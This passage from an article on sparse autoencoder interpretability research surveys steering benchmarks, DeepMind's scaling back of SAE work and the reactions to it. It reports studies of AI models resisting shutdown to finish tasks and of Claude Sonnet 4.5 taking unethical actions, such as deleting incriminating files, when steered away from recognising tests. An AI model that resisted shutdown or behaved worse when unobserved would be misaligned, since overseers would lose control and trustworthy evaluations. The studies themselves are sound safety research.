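| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original AxBench scores. But their own rerun scored higher than the original even before they removed any latents. Relative to that rerun, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest the difference between the rerun and the original may have arisen because they drew different instructions or because an outside language model is an unstable judge. They also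 used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Another likely reason is the order of their calculations. AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages over the answers. Arad and colleagues first averaged each kind of points over a concept's five test answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and another does the reverse:

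| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

AxBench would give this concept 0, and Arad and colleagues would give it 1.2, although neither answer is good. Averaging first can raise a score but never lower it, so Arad and colleagues' SAE results are not strictly comparable with the published scores of the other methods.

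The selection also removes concepts from the SAE's average when their latents have low output scores, while the averages for LoRA and prompting still cover all the concepts. The results therefore show that SAEs steer fairly well when they have a suitable latent, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that its latent is one of those removed. Still, computing the output score takes a single run of the model and no labelled data, so they can at least use it to identify latents that are unlikely to work.

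Choosing which latents to combine is also difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several methods that rank latents and steer with the top k. Steering did not improve steadily with k under any of them, because latents with little effect, or even the opposite effect, began to outweigh the useful ones. The researchers then kept the top 50 latents and added 50 chosen at random from those ranked 50 to 150. Some of these sets steered better than the top 100. This suggests that the rankings are a poor guide to which latents steer well, although a few random sets will do better by luck if enough are tried.

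### Choosing latents with labelled posts

Jørgensen and Hansen set out to replace the faulty descriptions with labels written by people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, question-and-answer sites whose users tag each post with its topics, such as "baseball". For every latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever this share was above some cutoff. They then scored each pair of latent and tag with a variant of F1:

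score = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + c × FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts correctly given the tag, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number that should have been given it but weren't. The weight c depends on how common the tag is. With the settings that Jørgensen and Hansen chose, a tag on 1% of posts has a c of about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. They think this helps because it favours latents that are active through much of a post, and so match its main topic rather than a passing mention. Ordinary F1, where c is 1, also worked well once they required each tag to appear on at least 50 posts.

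They removed latents with very low output scores and kept the 50 best pairs. To steer, they clamped the latent to a strength α but added the SAE's reconstruction error back in. If z is the latent's natural strength and d its direction, everything else cancels out, and the effect is

new activation = old activation + (α − z) × d

Arad and colleagues passed on the SAE's output without adding back the reconstruction error, so by their description the steered model also lost whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths and chose the best one for each latent.

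On several forums, SAE steering matched the LoRA score from AxBench, which is about 0.6 for this model. The gains also appeared at layer 17, which Jørgensen and Hansen had not used for tuning. According to the paper's full title, SAEs can outperform simple baselines. SAE steering did beat the published score for difference-in-means, but Jørgensen and Hansen write that it is "still not fully competitive with prompting". This is unsurprising, since LoRA also scored well below prompting in AxBench.

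Even the comparison with LoRA is inexact, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, where the concepts were the automatic descriptions, and did not train LoRA on their own tags. Their one- or two-word tags are easier targets. Prompting also improved when they ran it on the tags, probably because the simpler labels made clearer prompts, and LoRA might well have improved too. Like Arad and colleagues, they also kept the concepts for which the SAE had a good latent, instead of starting from a list of concepts and testing how many the SAE could steer.

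On the scores for the concept alone, latents chosen by the new method came close to prompting, so most of them made the model write about the topic of their tag. The rest of the gap in the overall score must come mainly from answers that were less fluent or strayed from the instruction.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tested which steps of their method mattered. Removing the output score, which is central to Arad and colleagues' method, made only a modest difference. Very sparse SAEs worked about as well as less sparse ones, so AxBench's choice of less sparse SAEs probably doesn't explain its low scores. The chosen latents steered better than random ones even with their original automatic descriptions. The method therefore seems to correct bad labels and also pick latents that are easier to steer with or had better descriptions to begin with.

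Some of the low scores were mistakes by the judge, which was itself a language model. With a latent for Spain turned up, the steered model wrote a comment in Spanish inside a piece of code, and the judge gave it no points for the concept. The judge also gave no points when, with a latent for cavalry turned up, the model mentioned a horse in an answer about the sentence "The chicken is ready to eat". In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the judge, but there was no clear bias towards one steering method. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with another group's SAEs, so it's not clear how far their result extends beyond Gemma.

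### When steering is useful anyway

AxBench tests only whether a method can add a topic to an answer, which is the easiest thing to do with a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen call SAE steering a form of controlled damage to the model, and they don't recommend it for products but see value in it for research. Researchers can use it to check a latent's description, which may reflect a coincidence in the texts used to write it. If turning up the latent makes the model write about the topic described, the description is probably right about the latent's effect. Jørgensen and Hansen's method for finding latents also needs only labelled data, so researchers could use it on networks that take no written instructions, such as those that process images or recordings of brain activity.

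Efficiency can be another reason to use steering vectors instead of prompts. A steering prompt adds tokens to every request, while a steering vector adds one direction to the activations. *On representation steering* (2025) treats efficiency as crucial but warns against vague claims that steering vectors are efficient, and recommends prompting as the first baseline.

The clearest practical use of steering so far was in a case where prompting was unlikely to help. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reported on safety tests that included 100 invented scenarios in which the new model had an opportunity to do something unethical. The model said it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never took the unethical action. The researchers wanted to know whether it would behave as well if it did not recognise the test. Telling the model that a scenario was real might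 not have convinced it, since a test could contain the same sentence.

The researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that seemed related to being tested. Ten were SAE latents, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. For one of these, they took the last-token activation on "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted the last-token activation on "The following is a real scenario." This is difference-in-means with a single example on each side. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found that directions made from so few examples mostly failed to steer Claude 3 Sonnet.

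Steering with each of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Some of them also raised the rate of unethical actions from zero, usually to between 1% and 5% and at most to 8 or 9%. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher rate, roughly 11%. Ten random latents at the same strength reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and led to no unethical actions, so disturbing the model alone does not explain the result.

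The SAE latents had no clear advantage over the simple pairs. In longer simulated conversations, the two directions that stood out for increasing several kinds of concerning behaviour were the "Fake or suspicious content" latent and the fictional-versus-real pair. Anthropic did not design the experiment to compare the two methods, though. The researchers gave all the latents the same length but let the lengths of the pair directions vary, and they adjusted the strengths by hand. They had also found some of the latents by looking for ones that pointed the same way as the pairs, so the two groups were not independent. With only 100 scenarios, a difference between rates of 2% and 4% would mean little. Still, the experiment shows that subtracting one sentence's activations from another's was enough for a task on which an SAE might have been expected to do better.

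It's less certain what the steering changed inside the model. Anthropic could not rule out that some directions mixed recognising tests with behaving ethically, in which case steering against them would have weakened both. In one example, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, and the researchers thought steering might simply have made its reasoning worse. The effect also varied between tests. Unethical actions rose only to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research and stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

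Two months later, Anthropic used the same approach on Claude Opus 4.5. Tim Hua, who was studying similar steering methods, writes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that it again reduced the model's remarks about testing but had little effect on the rate of misaligned behaviour. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled its test scenarios. Hua guesses that this change made good behaviour depend less on the model recognising a test, but he would have preferred the remarks to fall to zero before trusting that the steering had worked.

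## Why did the DeepMind team scale back its SAE research?

The team scaled back because it no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, and it thought the field's large investment in them had been justified only by the hope that they would. The result on harmful requests would not have changed its plans by itself. Smith and colleagues also considered failures in classification, steering and unlearning, known defects such as absorption, and a short list of successes, most of which they considered niche or contrived.

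### What the team announced

In an informal post on 26 March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research (work on understanding and improving SAEs) "for the moment". The post presented results that the team did not think suited a paper. They planned to keep using SAEs as one tool among others, and they speculated that the field had invested somewhat too much in them.

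They did not say that:

- SAEs are useless, or that nobody should work on them;
- the team was giving up on SAEs for good;
- today's flaws will remain in future SAEs, since it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one;
- finding the concepts in a model's activations matters less than before (they still called this a crucial problem).

The team said that SAEs were unlikely to be a game-changer any time soon and might never be one. They thought the same of related tools such as transcoders, which are built like SAEs but imitate what one component of a model computes instead of reconstructing an activation.

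The team's argument depends on what people want SAEs for. One aim is to list the true concepts inside a model. The team thought current SAEs were far from doing this, and was not sure that such concepts exist. A more modest aim is an imperfect picture that is still good enough to explain a strange failure, or to notice that a model is only pretending to share its developers' goals. The team reasoned that if SAEs were getting closer to this second aim, they should already make something new possible. It would have considered SAEs a success if they had beaten a good baseline, or had come close to one while working in a clearly different way.

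### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

The evidence on classification and steering came from the 113-dataset study and AxBench. For unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, the team cited *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (October 2024). In that study, Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make two small Gemma chat models forget facts that could help someone build a biological weapon.

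The researchers used 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The older of the two models answered 44% correctly, but it would get about 25% by guessing among the four options. So they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options, which left about 13.5% of them. A model that had forgotten the answer and always chose option A would be right in only six of the 24 orders.

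They chose latents by discarding those that were often active on Wikipedia text and ranking the rest by how often they were active on texts about bioweapons. They set each chosen latent to a fixed negative value on tokens where it was active and left it unchanged on all others.

One latent responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. The researchers tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, where the right answer was A:

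| Strength given to the latent | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to −5 | Almost none; at 0, A has a probability above 0.99 |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −18 to −20 | C has a probability above 0.99 |

Switching the latent off therefore did nothing, and the model gave the wrong answer only when the researchers pushed the latent far in the opposite direction. This did not worsen its answers to unrelated questions, even at −30. With the latent pushed this way, the model got 19 of the 24 orders wrong, about as many as expected if it had lost the answer. For other latents and questions, the number wrong ranged from 2 to 24.

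One latent covers only a small part of biology, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped 10, 20 or 50 at once. They compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on dangerous text and preserves them on ordinary text. Both methods could lower the score on the dangerous questions by similar amounts. The SAE method did more damage to answers about subjects such as history and geography, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. The researchers concluded that the SAE method's side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's, and that either SAEs or the intervention method would have to change a lot for the approach to succeed.

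RMU was an imperfect baseline. After RMU, the older Gemma model chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%, so some of the apparent forgetting may have come from a change in how it answers multiple-choice questions. The SAE method may have had a similar problem. When Farrell and colleagues kept the chosen latents as triggers but pushed the activation along the directions of random latents, the older model "forgot" just as much. The SAE may have been useful there mainly for detecting biology. On the newer model, random directions worked much worse, so the choice of direction mattered there. In both models the knowledge stayed in the weights, because the method changes only activations.

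Other researchers kept studying how to use SAEs for unlearning. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) appeared in the same month as the DeepMind announcement, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) followed a year and a half later.

### A success with regular expressions

The team's main example of an SAE beating proper baselines was a case study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues. The start-up Benchify used a language model to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many unusual inputs to find bugs. The company wanted tests without regular expressions (compact patterns for matching text), but the model kept writing them. According to Marks, the company had already tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the answers. Karvonen and colleagues used SAE latents to detect regular expressions as the model wrote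 them and to steer it away from them. This worked better than doing the same with directions from supervised probes.

Marks thought this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem that someone had actually run into. He was surprised that steering beat prompting. The instructions seem to have been so long that the model could not follow them all, and fixing one fault in the prompt brought out another. He guessed that larger models would not have this difficulty. He also thought there was about a 30% chance that the researchers had been unlucky with their training data for the probes.

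Some simple alternatives remained. A commenter asked why Benchify could not detect regular expressions in the output and sample again. Arthur Conmy, a member of the DeepMind team, had suggested checking the output every 100 tokens or so, going back if a regular expression had appeared, and inserting a comment telling the model not to use one. Benchify had not put the SAE system into production because it was prioritizing other work.

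Smith and colleagues considered most such successes niche or contrived, and noted that "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an SAE can probably capture easily. This case is niche, but calling it contrived seems unfair because a real company had the problem. The team also saw "signs of life" in using SAEs for unlearning in image generators, auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about labelled texts.

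### How much do four failures show?

Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat baselines. A small calculation shows when this inference is strong. Suppose that a game-changing method would beat the baselines on half of all tasks, and a niche method on a tenth:

| Result | Probability if game-changing | Probability if niche | Ratio |
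|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| Four independent failures | 0.06 | 0.66 | 10.5 |

One failure is weak evidence for either possibility over the other, which agrees with the team's view that no single negative result should change anyone's mind much. Four independent failures would be strong evidence, but four failures with the same cause would count for little more than one.

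The four experiments (on classification across the 113 datasets, steering, unlearning and harmful requests) were far from independent. All of them used Gemma models and Gemma Scope SAEs for their main results, so a fault in those SAEs could have affected them all. The classification study found much the same on Llama with another group's SAEs, which makes such a fault less likely to be the whole explanation. Nanda was also the senior author of the classification study and Conmy was an author of the unlearning study, so only AxBench, the steering study, came from a group without a member of the DeepMind team.

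In each task, the researchers knew beforehand which concept they wanted to detect, remove or add, and could collect examples of it. Supervised methods work best in that situation, so the failures are weaker evidence about whether SAEs help when nobody knows what to look for. But researchers had a strong incentive to publish successes, and after more than a year of heavy investment they had few that included a clear comparison with baselines.

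The team found it unexpectedly hard to decide how much weight to give such results. Smith and colleagues warned that a success may be cherry-picked, that a failure may only mean the task was a poor fit for SAEs, and that even several successes might not be enough to justify training them. They still thought tests on practical tasks were among the best evidence available.

In the comments, one member of the team compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. Such methods give a quick first impression, but they often miss things or draw odd boundaries, and a supervised method will probably do better once a researcher has a hypothesis. The team member was also unsure whether SAEs were a better source of hypotheses than studying a model's outputs, which requires no expensive training first.

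### What the team still wanted from SAE research

Smith and colleagues wanted much less work on lowering reconstruction error at a given sparsity. They recommended choosing a known defect, finding its cause, changing the training and checking that the defect has shrunk, as the designers of Matryoshka SAEs had done with absorption. They also saw value in SAEs of acceptable quality that need less compute, since people who no longer expect an SAE to find a model's true concepts can accept a somewhat worse one if it saves a lot of compute. The team could imagine returning to SAE research if it found an important and workable direction, or if others made significant progress on the core problems.

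The announcement itself contained an example of the recommended kind of work. Some latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and people often cannot interpret them. The usual L0 penalty does little to prevent this because it depends only on the average number of active latents. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. In simplified form, with fᵢ for the share of tokens on which latent i is active,

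penalty = λ × sum over all latents of (fᵢ + fᵢ² / f₀)

The constant f₀ sets the frequency at which the second term begins to dominate. With λ = 1 and f₀ = 0.1, two latents give these penalties:

| How often the two latents are active | L0 penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% of tokens | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 20% and 0% of tokens | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The new penalty removed most of the very frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. But the team had not tested the resulting SAEs on probing or steering, and it suspected the change might only split each unreadable latent into several rarer ones. A team member said they would probably have checked the idea further if they had continued SAE work.

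The post also recommended weighting each latent's autointerp score by how often the latent is active. The average usually weights all latents equally, so an SAE could score well with thousands of rarely active latents for particular word pairs, even if a few unreadable latents did nearly all the reconstruction. Weighting by how often latents are active prevents this.

The team planned to shift to comparing models before and after a stage of training (model diffing), studying models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's strategy post of 1 December 2025, describes a project that combined the first and third. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, compared the predictions of a reasoning model with those of the base model it came from.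 The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model could continue fairly well after "Wait" but was bad at telling when to write it. When the researchers let the base model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to backtrack, the combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

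### The December 2025 account

By the summer of 2025, Nanda had given up hoping that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, said Nanda now thought that identifying 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful if researchers combined it with other safety methods. In the December post, the whole team adopted this as its strategy.

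The Google DeepMind team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024, when it spent much of the year on SAEs and measured its progress by reconstruction error and sparsity. It had found designs with lower error, but did not know how low the error had to be or what lower error would make possible. The team felt it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could provide a readable account of any activation. It learned far more from the tests on harmful requests and unlearning, and thought it could not have reached its decision with any confidence without them.

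The post calls such tests proxy tasks, meaning measurable problems in today's models that stand in for a larger goal, which the team calls a North Star. If the goal is to discover hidden aims in future AI systems, for example, researchers can train a model to have a secret aim and ask colleagues who don't know the aim to find it. But a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that only flags cases where a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and miss real deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

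The team also recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only when these fail. The post's leading example is Anthropic's attempt to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests. The team stresses that the best method was a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, although in 2024 it would have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier. This slightly overstates the result, since one SAE latent also stood out, but SAEs still did no better even though they took more resources.

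The same example fits less well with the advice to choose a proxy task early. According to the post, the Anthropic work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, who led the work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. The Google DeepMind team attributes his success partly to good judgment and early access to new models. It advises most researchers to limit open exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task that can confirm what they have found. The team's members disagree about how much curiosity-driven basic science to do.

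The post also mentions a counterexample, in which another group found that SAE classifiers seemed better at detecting personal information in text, though not when all the data was in English.

### Shutdown resistance without an SAE

A mid-2025 investigation by the DeepMind team is an example of the simpler approach. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The DeepMind team investigated whether this behaviour came from a drive to survive in Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's leading models, and reported its findings in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*.

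The model had to solve a series of maths problems, fetching each one with a command, and then submit its answers. When it fetched the third problem, it also received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. Obeying meant that it could not submit anything. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if its very next action was to use the command. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

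| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Warned in advance and told to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, and told that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the model had submitted its answers | 100% |

The researchers got the idea for the third version by reading the model's reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after a warning, it had written that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, its reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour, without using the model's activations.

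In some of the 93% of episodes that failed in the first version, the model only looked around or tried to submit early, which Palisade would not have counted as sabotage. Zero failures in 1,000 episodes is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The clearer instructions worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 episodes each, but Palisade's own attempts at clearer wording reduced resistance without ending it. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and confirms that wording matters a great deal. One commenter objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what people fear from more capable systems, even if a clear instruction can override it for now. An SAE would not obviously settle this dispute about what the behaviour means for safety.

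The case supports trying simple methods first, but it can't show that they will always be enough, because Gemini wrote down the reasoning that explained its actions. A model that hid its reasons, or did not put them into words, would be harder to study this way. The team member who compared SAEs to clustering similarly argued for continuing interpretability research because methods that ignore a model's internals may stop being enough.

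### Gemma Scope 2 and the work of 2026

Less than three weeks after the strategy post, the team released its largest collection of SAEs so far. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The SAEs and transcoders have more than a trillion parameters in total, and producing them required storing about 110 petabytes of data. The company believed this was the largest open set of interpretability tools released by any AI lab.

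Releasing Gemma Scope 2 was consistent with the team's earlier decision, which deprioritised only research on the SAE method itself. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that this research remains a low priority and offers the collection as a tool for others, who would otherwise have to pay for the training. The design also follows the March findings. The team trained SAEs on the base models and fine-tuned a version of each for the chat models, added a penalty against latents that activate very often, and used a form of the Matryoshka loss. In its public announcement, the company credited the Matryoshka technique with resolving certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope, while the team claimed in its own post only that it helps reduce absorption.

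Still, a release of this size is hard to reconcile with the view that the field had over-invested in SAEs, especially since the team had called for cheaper ones. It makes more sense if SAEs are worth having once someone else has trained them, which is close to what the team had argued. Nanda also helped write *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to the method for a general audience, published that October.

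The team has continued in the new direction in 2026. Joshua Engels, who co-wrote the 113-dataset study and has since published with the team, lists a fourth set of its informal research updates and a joint paper from June. He also lists a project to find ways of getting a general sense of how a model behaves in training, testing or everyday use, to discover new behaviours and find the causes of known ones.

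## How did other researchers answer the decision?

Other researchers mostly accepted the DeepMind team's results but disagreed about what they implied. Some thought the team had chosen tasks that didn't suit SAEs, while others thought the results should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole. Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire kept working on unsupervised methods, but by late 2026 researchers at both were also arguing that people can interpret a model's neurons directly, without an SAE.

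### Unsupervised methods and discovery

Tom McGrath of Goodfire replied on X that the announcement confused him a little, perhaps because he and the team had different ideas of what interpretability is for. (Marks copied the exchange into the comments on the DeepMind post.) McGrath preferred to speak of "interpreter models" rather than SAEs, since Goodfire cared about the goal more than the method. He was excited about such models because he thought unsupervised learning was the only way to learn something really new, whereas a probe finds only what someone has already thought of.

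Nanda partly agreed. He still thought SAEs were promising for finding concepts nobody had looked for. He said the team had tested the more demanding of the early hopes, that SAEs would give crisp and complete representations. Most of the good uses he knew of were in discovery and in suggesting hypotheses. He leaned towards making these the field's central focus but wasn't sure. His dispute with McGrath was therefore mostly about how much to invest in discovery, which the probing experiments could not resolve.

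The team member who compared SAEs to clustering algorithms also thought SAEs could suggest hypotheses, but no longer expected them to reveal the directions a model actually uses. Marks found the comparison helpful. He had always treated SAEs as a fancy form of clustering, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms, and had not realised how many people hoped SAEs would produce a complete list of features. He agreed that those people had good reason to change their minds.

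### What a simple baseline's win counts against

Marks objected to treating every bad result as a result about SAEs. If a method from outside interpretability solves a task, he argued, the task needed interpretability less than people had thought, and the whole field should lose some credit. He sorted the evidence roughly as follows:

| Finding | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| SAEs reconstruct activations poorly, or their latents are not clean | SAEs in particular |
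| Linear probes also expose spurious correlations in datasets | Mostly SAEs, since reading a probe this way is arguably interpretability too |
| Searching training data by meaning works well in an auditing exercise | Almost entirely interpretability as a whole |
| A baseline from outside interpretability beats SAEs at a task | Interpretability as a whole |

He put most uses of linear probes in the last row. Someone who trains a probe to flag harmful requests but never examines its direction has built a classifier without interpreting anything.

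By the same rule, prompting's large lead in the AxBench steering results counts against interpretability in general, because prompting does not involve a model's internals. Difference-in-means also scored higher than the SAE, and that counts against SAEs in particular, because difference-in-means changes activations just as an SAE does.

Conmy agreed with most of this. He had lowered his expectations of interpretability as a whole, and since the team's first experiments he had worked mainly on evaluations and other uses of model internals. He still thought SAEs had produced too little for the effort the field had put into them.

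Marks was also disappointed with the tasks that researchers had picked, and thought they had shown poor judgement about where interpretability had a realistic chance of helping. He did welcome the turn to practical tests, and gave Nanda some of the credit for it. Nanda conceded that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions. He was most interested in tasks that involve debugging or understanding a model, partly because of an auditing exercise that Marks had worked on.

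### Oversight without the right data

Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value lies in finding problems nobody anticipated. He thought most of it lies in checking how a model reaches its answers when no dataset isolates the part that people worry about. For example, a model may have learned to give the answer it believes is correct, or the answer people believe is correct. Both habits produce the same answers when people are right, so researchers can't tell from labelled answers which one the model has.

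His example of a solution was SHIFT, a method from his own earlier work, which he had applied to classifying short biographies by profession. Suppose every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman. Let p be +1 for a professor and −1 for a nurse, and let g be +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. Three different classifiers then fit the data equally well:

| Classifier's score | Male professor | Female nurse | Female professor |
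|---|---|---|---|
| p | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| g | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| ½p + ½g | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The training data contain no female professors, so the labels don't favour the first classifier. With SHIFT, a person looks at the latents that the classifier relies on and removes those that seem to concern gender. In the third classifier, this leaves ½p, which has the right sign for everyone. The person has to know that gender is the problem but doesn't need any examples labelled by gender. Marks knew of only one other technique that could work under these conditions, concept bottleneck networks, which make decisions using concepts that people have named in advance.

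The demonstration later became somewhat less convincing because deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had expected and became less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated correlations. But he did not think this undermined the argument that interpretability could solve such problems when almost nothing else can.

One commenter asked him whether he expected such problems to arise in practice. The commenter thought that researchers willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could usually solve them by putting the same work into creating the missing data. This would clearly work in the biography task, since anyone can write about a female professor. It is harder for the model that tells people what they believe, because the missing examples are questions that people get wrong but researchers can answer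 correctly. Such questions become scarcer as models come to know more than the people who judge them.

SHIFT also fits a view Marks had held since at least 2024, that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a rough understanding should be useful already. He doubted that a complete and highly accurate account of a model would be worth much more than an approximate one. The DeepMind team had reasoned similarly when it demanded that SAEs make something new possible now. Both sides therefore accepted practical tests, but they disagreed about whether a sparse probe for harmful requests was a good test.

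### Critics of the whole approach

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the outcome "entirely foreseeable". In a comment on the team's December 2025 strategy post, he thanked Nanda for explaining the change openly, since most people change direction quietly. Hendrycks had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 research agenda, because he doubted that mechanistic interpretability would succeed. Earlier in 2025, he had published the article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* in AI Frontiers. He blamed the approach's long dominance on poor thinking habits in the AI safety community, including too much deference to Chris Olah, who led much of the early work.

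Hendrycks can fairly say that he was early. But in the December post, the DeepMind team reports partial progress with practical uses for safety, and says only that near-complete reverse-engineering remains far out of reach.

*Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes hosted at Stanford on a satirical verse about interpretability, makes the same criticism more lightly. One line mocks SAEs because training them is more art than science. The notes also repeat the complaint that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple data analysis.

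Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, distrusted the December post's reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and work that pays off within ten years. He argued that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity and that its uses are nearly impossible to predict. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to forecast, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world.

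Ngo also complained more broadly that much of AI safety research no longer tries to solve the problem of misaligned AI. He first described pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction. After Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March announcement, objected, Ngo explained that he mainly meant other parts of the field. Shah replied that some people sincerely believe modest steps can greatly reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way.

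Another commenter said that curiosity had also driven the development of AI, and so had helped create the danger. Ngo answered that the field's early researchers had really been trying to understand cognition. In his view, the rise of deep learning led researchers to put that aim on hold and pursue results that are easier to measure.

The DeepMind team had anticipated some of these responses. It wrote in its post that ambitious reverse-engineering might still work with more time and investment, and that it did not want others to stop. It also left room for curiosity, but suggested limiting open exploration to about two weeks because a project can be intellectually satisfying without being important.

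The team's regrets about 2024 don't clearly support either side. Its SAE work that year wasn't tied to a practical task, which Ngo would accept, but much of it aimed to reduce reconstruction error. That is closer to the pursuit of measurable scores that Ngo complains about than to curiosity.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the best-known case for continuing the ambitious programme. He wrote in an essay on his website that recent advances had raised the possibility of understanding the inner workings of AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful, and that it is essentially unprecedented for people to build a technology they understand so poorly. His argument is about why understanding AI matters, so someone could accept it and still agree with the DeepMind team about SAEs.

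### Transcoders, written explanations and probes

In the same week as the DeepMind announcement, Anthropic published its work on attribution graphs, which show how a model gets from a prompt to its next word. An SAE can't show this by itself, because it splits up an activation without explaining how the model computed it. Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, one of the two main components of each layer). Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and help to imitate the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

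imitated MLP output at layer m = sum over layers l ≤ m of W(l→m) × f(l)

Here f(l) is the list of latent strengths at layer l, and W(l→m) contains the directions along which those latents write to layer m. The researchers replace the real MLPs with the imitation and draw a graph of how strongly each active latent affects the others. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph passes through latents related to Texas to reach "Austin".

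The DeepMind team had just predicted that transcoders were no more likely than SAEs to be a game-changer. Conmy called the new work exciting but thought a lot still had to go right before it brought real benefits for safety. The team member who had compared SAEs to clustering liked it more than Conmy did. This researcher praised its methods for pruning huge graphs and its use of manual corrections, which make sense once people stop expecting latents to be a model's true units.

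OpenAI did not give up on SAEs either, and Tillman and Mossing's partly favourable tests on GPT-4o appeared a month after the announcement.

By 2026, some of the people in this dispute were working together on a different unsupervised method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an autoencoder that uses written text instead of a dictionary. Kantamneni had led the 113-dataset study, and the other authors include Marks and Mossing, all now at Anthropic. The method uses two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation x into a written description, and the second turns the description back into an activation x̂:

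x → description → x̂

Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such autoencoders for three Claude models and found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. For example, the descriptions mention traits of the user that the model could infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. Anthropic also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

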